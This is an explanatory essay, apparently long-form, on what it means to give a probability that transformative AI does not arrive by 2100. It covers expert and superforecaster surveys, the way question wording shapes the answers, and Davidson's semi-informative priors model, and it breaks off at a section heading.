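# The probability that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100

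## What does it mean to give a probability that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most forecasters who expect it this century still give some probability, often between 10% and 30%, that it will not arrive by 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports spring 2026 results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists whom the institute surveys repeatedly. The median expert gave an 80% probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be recognized before 2100, which leaves a 20% probability that it would not.

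The panellists were forecasting whether, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's own panellists will agree that AGI exists. The 20% is the probability that this does not happen, which is different from the probability that AI research fails. AGI here means a system on commercial sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

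So the 20% covers many different futures, and AI disappoints in only some of them. Researchers might never work out how to build such a system, or might not manage it until 2110. They might build one that masters every office job except two or three, which would not count because the definition requires "every occupation". A government might own one and keep it off the market. The system might cost ten times a human wage. A war might wreck the chip industry. Or the system might be on sale at a low price while half the panel declines to call it AGI.

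### Impossible, never, and not by 2100

People often confuse three claims: that transformative AI is impossible, that it will never arrive, and that it will not arrive by 2100. Each claim implies the next, but not the other way round. Humanity could have the ability to build transformative AI and never use it, because of a lasting ban or because civilisation collapses first. If transformative AI arrived in 2130, the third claim would be true and the first two false.

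Only the last claim matters for a forecast that ends in 2100. Non-arrival is the outcome in which no transformative AI exists by the end of that year, whatever happens afterwards, and the residual probability is what a forecast leaves for it: 100% minus the probability of arrival by 2100. (LEAP's cut-off, "before 2100", falls a year earlier, a difference too small to matter.)

If transformative AI is impossible, it will never arrive, and if it never arrives, it will not arrive by 2100. Each of these claims must therefore be at least as probable as the one before it. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give 2% to "impossible", 7% to "never" and 20% to "not by 2100". Her 20% then consists of 2 points for impossibility, 5 for a technology that people could build but never do, and 13 for arrival after 2100.

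A common reply to sceptics is that human brains exist, so general intelligence must be physically possible. If our forecaster fully accepts this, her forecast barely changes. She removes the 2 points for impossibility, which leaves 18 points of non-arrival out of a remaining 98, so her probability of non-arrival falls from 20% to a little over 18%. Likewise, someone who says transformative AI won't arrive this century doesn't need to prove that it is impossible.

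### Effects and abilities

Forecasters define transformative AI by its effects on the world, unlike AGI, which is defined by what it can do. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in *AI Timelines* as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Ajeya Cotra, who used quantities from brains and evolution to estimate how much computation such AI would need, also defines it by its effects. The philosopher Toby Ord gives more concrete markers in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, such as AI that has put half of all people permanently out of work or doubled the global rate of technological progress. He also includes AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, but that is an ability, so his list mixes the two kinds of definition.

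AGI is defined by what a system can do. The term usually means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and Tom Davidson's forecasting model uses it this way. LEAP uses a strict version of this definition that adds a condition on price.

AGI could arrive without transformative AI, because LEAP's definition lets AGI cost up to five times as much as a human. Imagine a system that does the work of any accountant, lawyer or engineer better than nine in ten of them, but charges $200 for work that a human does for $50. It would count as AGI, yet most firms would have no reason to replace anyone with it. They would use it where people are scarce or too slow, and the economy might look much as before. For this to matter in 2100, the price would have to stay high for decades. The definition allows that, though computing prices have rarely behaved that way.

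LEAP's 20% therefore differs somewhat from the probability that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100. It excludes worlds where AGI arrives but changes little, and it includes worlds where AI transforms the economy but falls short in a few occupations.

### Credence and calibration

All of these numbers are credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. It can't be a frequency here, because the years to 2100 will happen only once. Someone with a credence of 20% should consider 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if transformative AI does not arrive by 2100. This ignores the fact that most buyers would die before the ticket paid out. Two well-informed people can hold different credences without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

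Credences can be tested for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about thirty of them. But calibration is measured over many forecasts, and a single outcome provides little evidence of it. If the century ends without transformative AI, someone who gave arrival an 80% probability will look worse than someone who gave it 60%, but the outcome will refute neither forecast, because it could refute only a forecast of 100%.

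### A curve that stops short of 100%

A forecast of arrival usually takes the form of a cumulative curve. For each year t, the curve shows F(t), the credence that the technology has arrived by the end of that year. It can rise or run flat, and it can never fall, since what has arrived by 2050 has also arrived by 2060. In this notation:

residual probability = 1 − F(2100) = P(arrives after 2100) + P(never arrives)

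If a forecaster gives any probability to transformative AI never arriving, their curve for the probability that it has arrived by each year levels off below 100%. For example, if they give "never" a 7% probability, the curve levels off at 93%.

LEAP's answers are enough to sketch such a curve. The institute asked for the dates conditionally: supposing that recognition of AGI does come before 2100, when? The Forecasting Research Institute gives the experts' median answer as 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. To get the overall probabilities one has to multiply by 80%:

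- by 2039: 0.25 × 80% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.50 × 80% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.75 × 80% = 60%
- by 2100: 80%

The curve flattens as it nears 2100. It gains 20 percentage points in the 11 years after 2039, another 20 in the next 15 years, and the last 20 over the following 35. Nobody can tell from the survey whether the curve would rise slowly to 95% by 2200 or stay near 80% permanently, because the question ends at 2100.

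The sum also corrects an easy misreading. A reader who hears "median 2050" will assume that the experts think AGI as likely as not by 2050. On these figures they give it about 40%. The curve crosses 50% at roughly 2057 or 2058, if one draws a straight line between the points for 2050 and 2065. (This is an approximation, since it multiplies medians that may come from different panellists.)

The panellists also answered a question about AI's effects, using the forecaster Nate Silver's scale of technologies' impact on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, well above the 20% that the sketched curve gives for AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median, but many panellists seem to expect AI to transform the world before it meets LEAP's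 definition of AGI.

Some published forecast curves cannot represent a chance that transformative AI never arrives. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed a large survey of AI researchers in which each respondent had given only three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Earlier analysts had fitted a Gamma distribution, a standard two-parameter shape, to these points. Every Gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, so the method treats even respondents who thought it might never happen as certain that it will. It can also shrink the probability left for late dates. One respondent had given 90% by 150 years after the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the remaining 10% to 0.02%. Adamczewski finds that the choice of curve makes only a small difference to the survey's overall results, so they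 are still usable. But the last few percent of any fitted curve should be treated with care, because that is where the residual probability is found.

### Why the median date says so little

A forecaster's median date is the date by which she gives transformative AI a 50% chance of having arrived. If that date is 2050, it implies only that her probability of arrival by 2100 is between 50% and 100%.

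Two forecasts can have similar medians but give different probabilities that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100. Karnofsky lists two such forecasts. Cotra's biological anchors method gives about a 50% chance of arrival by 2055 and about 80% by 2100, while Karnofsky's own overall view is about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The medians are only five years apart, but the probabilities of no arrival by 2100 are about 20% and 33%. The disagreement is about the later decades. If transformative AI has not arrived by the median year, the biological anchors figures imply a 60% chance that it arrives by 2100 (30 of the remaining 50 percentage points), and Karnofsky's imply about one in three.

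A forecast with an early median can still leave a sizeable probability that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100. Ord's median is 2038, and Forethought gives his 80% interval as 3 to 100 years. That puts 10% of his probability after about 2126, and so somewhat more than 10% after 2100.

A toy model shows how a forecaster's median arrival date can change while her probability of no arrival by 2100 stays the same. Suppose she sees an 80% chance that no serious obstacle exists, in which case arrival is equally likely at any time between the start of 2030 and the start of 2060. She gives the other 20% to some obstacle that prevents arrival until after 2100. Her median is then late 2048. If progress speeds up and she shortens the window to 2030–2045, her median moves more than nine years earlier, to 2039. Her probability of no arrival by 2100 is still 20%, because the faster progress didn't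 change her estimate of whether an obstacle exists. Other news could change both, so a shift in the median alone doesn't show whether the probability of no arrival has changed.

Adamczewski's remedy for the misleading median is to quote two points on the curve, such as the years by which the probability of arrival reaches 20% and 80%. For the question of non-arrival, the more useful second point is the probability of arrival by 2100.

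### When people cannot agree that it has happened

The reception of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, suggests that transformative AI could arrive without everyone noticing. OpenAI claims in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, confirmed that score for a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, but measured 62.7% on the standard setup that it uses to compare companies. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the test's closed, rule-bound environments lack the open-endedness of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary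 Marcus (2026) objected in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that success on the test, though impressive, does not prove AGI, and he expected many failures on open-ended real tasks.

OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its announcement, but its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he believes the company has reached it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Marcus complained that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition.

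Most of the difficulty comes from the lack of a definition. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. LEAP's standard, expert performance on 90% of the tasks in every desk job, is higher than the Charter's, and Astra very probably doesn't meet it. OpenAI reports that the model scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, which is hard to reconcile with expert performance across desk jobs.

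Ord thinks vague terms like AGI are still worth having. He compares forecasters to hikers who see a cloud on a distant mountain and plan for walking through it. The cloud is a useful concept from the valley. Once the hikers are in the haze, none of them can say which step took them into the cloud, but after enough climbing they all agree that they are above it.

For a forecast about 2100, the comparison is mostly reassuring. If AI keeps improving for another seven decades, the disagreement will be about the year transformative AI arrived. The vagueness matters if progress stalls at systems that some experts call AGI and others do not. Under LEAP's rule, a majority of the panel then decides, so AGI has not arrived if 51% say no. Some of the 20% covers that case. A definition based on effects is less vulnerable to this problem, but not immune. Historians still argue about when the industrial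 revolution began, but hardly about whether it happened.

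## What probabilities have experts and forecasters given?

The forecasts in the table below imply probabilities of non-arrival by 2100 that range from 13% to 97%. The range is this wide mostly because the forecasts are about different events. Those about AGI or transformative AI in general terms imply a probability between 13% and 33%.

Besides LEAP, the figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), Samotsvety Forecasting, AI Impacts and one individual, Karnofsky. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT in 2022, and Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the results. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts on AI and other global risks debated in teams and competed for prizes. Samotsvety Forecasting is a small team whose members have done well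 in public forecasting competitions. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace has led all four rounds of that survey and answers objections to its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

Only the two LEAP rows below are current. Everyone else answered before 2025, so their rows carry an H for history.

| Date | Group | Sample size | Event | Probability by 2100 | Residual |
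|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP experts | at least 264, with superforecasters | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists (before 2100) | 80% | 20% |
| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | at least 264, with experts | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists (before 2100) | 80% | 20% |
| Dec 2024 (H) | AI researchers, AI Impacts | 1,580 in the whole survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | just over 50% | just under 50% |
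| Oct 2023 (H) | AI researchers, AI Impacts | 774 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | under 50% | over 50% |
| Jan 2023 (H) | Samotsvety | group aggregate | A machine can pass for human against a top-5% person who has experts to consult | 81% | 19% |
| 2022 (H) | Samotsvety | 11 | AI transforms the world as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would | 73% | 27% |
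| Oct 2022 (H) | XPT superforecasters | 27–32 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 74.8% | 25.2% |
| Oct 2022 (H) | XPT, all experts | 12–15 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 85% | 15% |
| Oct 2022 (H) | XPT, AI experts only | 5 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 87% | 13% |
| Nov 2022–Feb 2023 (H) | XPT superforecasters, follow-up survey | 78 | World GDP in some year exceeds 115% of the previous record | 3% | 97% |
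| 2021 (H) | Karnofsky | 1 | Transformative AI | about 67% | about 33% |

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, would be 127 at the end of 2100, so the question in effect uses him as a stand-in for a well-informed judge. Only five AI experts answered it, so their median of 87% is the answer of the one expert in the middle.

Superforecasters' estimates have risen substantially for the next few decades but only a little for 2100. In 2022 they gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it arrives by then. Together these imply a 40% chance by 2047. The probability for mid-century has therefore roughly doubled, while the probability of no AGI by 2100 has fallen from 25% to 20%.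 This comparison is rough because the panels and questions differ. Experts' estimates show even less change. The XPT's small expert group gave 45.5% by 2050 and 85% by 2100, slightly more than LEAP's experts give now.

Older surveys implied an even lower probability of non-arrival. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence by 2075. That leaves at most a 10% probability of non-arrival by 2100, half of what LEAP's experts give today. The difference is more likely to come from surveying different people than from experts becoming more doubtful during a decade of fast progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, since people who are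 optimistic about the field may be more likely to end up in the sample.

Samotsvety changed the event it was forecasting between its two estimates, from an economic transformation to a conversation test in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. The eight-point rise around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may therefore not be a trend. The team had also already given 81% in 2022, for transformative AI on the assumption that no catastrophe comes first. If it meant roughly the same thing by AGI and transformative AI, its two answers from 2022 imply about a 10% chance that a catastrophe does come first, because 0.81 × 0.90 is about 0.73.

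### Three events, one group of forecasters

The XPT's superforecasters considered several milestones, and their residuals range from a few percent to almost 100%.

The easiest milestone was a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn an old Atari game from 100 hours of play. The forecasters' median date for it was 2060, and they put 5% on dates after 2120, so their probability that it does not arrive by 2100 is somewhat above 5%. The corresponding probability is 25% for Bostrom affirming that AGI exists and 97% for economic growth above 15% in a single year.

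Growth of 15% a year doubles the world economy in five years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. The superforecasters gave growth above 15% a probability of 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the follow-up survey. If we treat the medians as one person's views, that person gives AGI that satisfies Bostrom a probability of about 74.8% and growth above 15% at most 3%. The probability of AGI without explosive growth is then at least 71.8%.

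The superforecasters may have concluded that AGI would spread slowly or run into limits that intelligence can't remove. Or they may have based their growth forecasts on economic history, in which the world economy has never grown that fast, without connecting them to their views on AI.

The follow-up survey gives some support to the second reading. In it, the superforecasters' median chance of growth above 15% was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. These forecasts are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The AI experts' median fell further, from 15% by 2070 to 5% by 2100. If each person's forecasts were consistent, the group's medians would be too. Hadshar finds a similar tension over AGI. About 26% of superforecasters gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed with the unqualified statement that it would arise within 50 years, or by 2072.

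Even a perfectly consistent 97% would be little evidence about transformative AI, because the XPT question's threshold of 15% annual growth is much higher than AI would need to reach to be transformative. The industrial revolution never pushed world growth anywhere near 15% a year. If AI raised growth from 3% to 6% for 50 years, the economy would grow to 18 times its starting size instead of about 4 times. Most people would call that transformative, but it would still count as a "no" on the XPT question.

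Another question in the follow-up survey comes closer. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. Samotsvety, using almost the same definition in 2022, gave 32% within 20 years. These two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed very widely, though they made their forecasts within months of each other. The gap between their forecasts for 2100 doesn't seem to result from some Samotsvety members' background in the effective altruism movement, where concern about advanced AI is common. The five members who had not been heavily involved in the movement gave 77% by then, slightly more than the whole team.

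### Tasks, occupations and "never"

The best-known example of question wording changing AI forecasts comes from the AI Impacts surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later.

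An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the forecast probability passes 50% before mid-century for tasks and is still below 50% in 2100 for occupations.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers differ, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before answering the question about full automation, respondents had estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had picked a job that they expected to be among the last to go. It seems plausible that someone who has just imagined a specific job that is hard to automate will give a later date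 than someone who has thought abstractly about "every task."

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it 21 months later, in September 2026. As Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports, the 50% date moved to 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The gap between the two dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in this round. The 2098 date means these researchers gave slightly better than even odds that every job will be automatable by 2100.

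That residual of almost 50% is not directly comparable with LEAP's 20%. Both AI Impacts questions include physical work, even wiring a house, while LEAP's excludes it. The AI Impacts questions also concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them. If a working system were banned worldwide, it would count as arrival for AI Impacts but as non-arrival for LEAP, because the system would not be on sale.

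These surveys also leave little room for "never". In the 2023 round, half the respondents gave the probability of arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, the longest ending in 2073. The other half gave the number of years until the probability of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone who sees a 15% chance that it will never happen can't give a number of years for 90%. Whatever that person entered, the analysts fitted a Gamma curve, which always climbs to 100%, and so counted the 15% as late arrival.

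Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for the number of years put a 50% chance at 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it at 34 years.

According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. Four of them (3.9%) said that AGI cannot be achieved. Another 22.3% said that it already exists, under a definition that requires performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The 3.9% is a share of respondents and should not be read as a probability, because the poll result would be the same if all the other researchers saw a 10% chance that AGI is unachievable.

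### How wording shapes a small probability

The LEAP team once made this mistake with its own data. In the panel's first wave, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) at first presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance that rapid progress would occur.

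Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is no more a probability here than in an election. A model that expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may well give her a 90% chance of winning. The pseudonymous writer titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, worked out how far the numbers can diverge. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is then:

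0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

She would write down 36% while believing 23%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, so it is unclear what the average answer measures.

The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the design. He argued that researchers can score a forecast only if something settles the outcome, and that a future panel's vote can do so where the facts are open to dispute. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which titotal called a fair point.

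Bouchard also complained that even the slowest scenario was ambitious. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Respondents might treat that as the minimum because they were offered nothing slower. A report author replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress than the scenario describes, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

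LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids the mix-up between shares and probabilities, because panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. But that probability still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel:

P(majority agrees) = P(AGI) × P(majority agrees if AGI exists) + P(no AGI) × P(majority agrees if it doesn't)

A panellist might give AGI itself an 85% chance. She thinks the panel has a 93% chance of recognising AGI if it arrives, and a 5% chance of announcing it wrongly if it doesn't. Her survey answer is then 0.85 × 0.93 + 0.15 × 0.05, or about 80%. A colleague might give AGI only 78%, but put the chance of recognition at 97% and the chance of a false announcement at 20%. His answer is also about 80%, so the survey results would hide the fact that she gives a 15% chance of no AGI and he gives 22%. An extra question on AGI itself could reveal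 this difference, although nobody could score the answers. titotal recommended much the same for the 2030 scenarios.

The format in which people give a probability also affects their answers, and the effect is larger for smaller probabilities. Bouchard cites a 2023 study published by the institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds of "1 in X" and saw examples for comparison, such as the chance of a lightning strike. The LEAP author who replied to Bouchard saw this as a problem of measuring very low probabilities, separate from ordinary wording effects.

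On that view, a residual of 20% is fairly reliable, since nobody who means one in five will write one in a million. The smaller probabilities that make up the residual are less reliable. A person who enters 2% for "transformative AI is impossible" may only mean "very unlikely", and might have written 1 in 10,000 if asked for odds.

Rounding also affects the residual, though less obviously. Someone who would say 84% on reflection may round it to 80%, which hardly changes her forecast of arrival but raises her residual from 16% to 20%, an increase of a quarter. That so many medians are exactly 80% is a reason not to read much into differences of three or four points.

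### The reasons that forecasters gave

Each XPT team summarized its members' arguments, and Hadshar collects the ones for longer timelines. Many are technical. Scaling, which means improving AI by training larger models with more data and computing power, might stop working, so that further progress would need new breakthroughs. Training data might run short. Each improvement might require more resources than the last, which would make the last improvements needed for AGI the hardest. Some forecasters expected obstacles that nobody had yet thought of.

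Other arguments were that war, an economic slump or a deliberate slowdown could hold AI back, or that an unrelated catastrophe could end the work. One team suggested that we might live in a simulation in which AGI cannot be built. Several pointed to the field's poor forecasting record, including failed predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

Most of these are reasons for delay, and only a very long delay matters for 2100. If a shortage of data moves arrival from 2050 to 2060, for example, AGI is no less likely to arrive by 2100. A slump would cause an even shorter delay. To delay AGI past 2100, one obstacle must last for most of a century, or several must follow one another. A catastrophe, a lasting ban or a deep scientific gap can each be enough alone. The teams sometimes disagreed about whether a factor would delay AI, and some thought that war would speed it up by setting off an arms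 race.

The technical arguments date from 2022, and some have held up better than others. One argument from forecasters was that generalisation is hard. The reply was that Gato, a single DeepMind model that could play games, caption images and move a robot arm, generalised impressively. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are a far stronger reply, though they too come from closed environments. The view that a breakthrough is needed is still common. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers thought that AGI requires a fundamental discovery, but only 3.9% thought AGI unachievable, so most of those who think a discovery is needed must also expect someone to make it.

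LEAP has gathered far more text than the XPT. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of panellists' reasoning from the first three waves to find the mechanisms behind forecasts of fast and slow progress, but the main questions in those waves covered only the period to 2030 or 2040. In spring 2026 the institute also asked panellists to forecast which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. A factor that blocks AGI until 2040 could still be overcome in the following six decades, so even a complete list of such factors would explain only part of the 20%.

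### How far opinion is spread

The experts in LEAP probably disagree a good deal about the chance of AGI by 2100, which the median of 80% doesn't show. Across all questions in the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. When the experts forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, the median was 60%, but a quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. If opinions about AGI by 2100 are even half as scattered, some experts would put the chance of no AGI by then at 5% and others at 40%, around a median of 20%.

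Debate narrowed the differences among superforecasters. Over the four months of the XPT, the standard deviation of their forecasts on Bostrom's affirmation fell by 42%. Among the five AI experts it roughly tripled, but one person changing their mind could have caused that. Convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who argue in the same teams for months may come to share mistakes.

Samotsvety's eleven members gave probabilities ranging from 45% to 80% for AGI by 2100, so even the most confident gave a 20% chance that it won't arrive by then. Assuming no catastrophe comes first, their estimates for transformative AI ranged from 45% to 99.5%.

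## What does the history of trying since 1956 imply?

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of artificial intelligence. In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson estimates how likely AGI should seem to someone who knows little more than that. He imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956 and has learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI does not exist yet. On his central estimate, this person should have given AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2100. That leaves an 80% chance that AGI does not arrive by then, four times the chance that LEAP's experts leave.

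### Laplace's rule and its first year

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the N days so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before any sunrise is observed, every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). One gets the same result by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of days with a sunrise.

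For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and so far every trial has failed. After n failed years, Laplace's rule gives the next year a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. There were 64 failed years from 1957 to 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance that all 16 years up to the end of 2036 fail as well is:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

The rule gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, the year Davidson uses for most of his results. Extending the same calculation to 2100 gives 55%.

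He rejects these figures because the rule is far too optimistic about 1956. With no failures yet, n is 0, so under the rule the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. Because the rule starts out so optimistic, its forecast is still too optimistic after 64 failures.

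The rule's answer also depends on how long a trial is assumed to last. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 99% with one-month trials, 91% with one-year trials and 83% with two-year trials, because the first trial has a 50% chance of success however short it is.

### The four inputs

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes in advance:

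- The first-trial probability is the chance given to success in the first year, or other unit, of effort.
- The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower that chance. (The name comes from Laplace's imaginary sunrise.)
- The start date is the point from which failures count as evidence.
- The trial definition says what one attempt is, such as a year of research or a given increase in computing power.

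If the first-trial probability is 1/N, there are v virtual successes, and n trials have failed, then:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century passes without success, the yearly chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, as if the forecaster had known almost exactly how hard AGI was before anyone tried. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/1100, which seems an overreaction, because a century of failure was never very surprising. Davidson therefore prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, and mostly uses 1.

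The choice of start date has a fairly small effect on the estimate. One could count failures from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Because technology moved far more slowly before 1956, Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, and all the years between 5000 BC and 1956 then count for only 139 to 220 modern ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, including them lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to about 3%.

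### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability affects the result most, and no theory gives its value. Davidson estimates it from reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to AGI to give a starting probability. He uses four and considers all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

He thinks the most informative comparison is with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list omits the fields that failed, he also makes a cautious estimate of a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. An optimistic estimate of 50% within 50 years corresponds to 1/50. Given how much science has achieved, he thinks that less than 3% within 100 years, or about 1/3000 on the first trial,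 would be too low.

The history of transformative technologies sets an upper limit on the chance of AGI in a given year, because AGI can't be more likely than transformative developments in general. Davidson puts this limit at 1/130, assuming that only two developments have ever changed work and society as much as AGI would and allowing for the faster progress of modern times. He admits that perhaps no past development has had a comparable impact.

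He gets another limit by imagining the same method applied to other technologies. If scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and each had a high chance of success per year, several should arrive every decade. He sets a limit of 1/100 to keep the expected number below half a technology per decade. The best data come from famous mathematical conjectures, the class that resembles AGI least. AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research.

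From this, Davidson takes a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, with 1/300 as his central value. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N means a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 years. A forecaster in 1956 would therefore have put the median date for AGI in 2255 using 1/300, or in 2055 using 1/100.

### The yearly version worked through

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of failure is 299/300 in the first year, 300/301 in the second and so on. When we multiply these fractions, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator:

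chance of no success in n years = 299 / (299 + n)

Counting from 1956, this gives:

- no AGI by 2020 (64 years): 299/363 = 82.4%
- no AGI by 2036 (80 years): 299/379 = 78.9%
- no AGI by 2100 (144 years): 299/443 = 67.5%

The first 64 failures had already happened by 2021, so we divide by their prior probability, 82.4%. The chance of no AGI by 2036 is then 363/379, or 95.8%, which gives Davidson's 4.2% chance of arrival. The chance of no AGI by 2100 is 363/443, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of arrival.

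Decades of failure to build AGI lower this model's forecast only slightly, although sceptics often cite them as a reason to expect more failure. The 64 failures reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364. Without that reduction, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.2% instead of 4.2%. The forecast is low almost entirely because the model starts in 1956 with the assumption that AGI would probably take centuries.

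### Adding the chance that AGI is impossible

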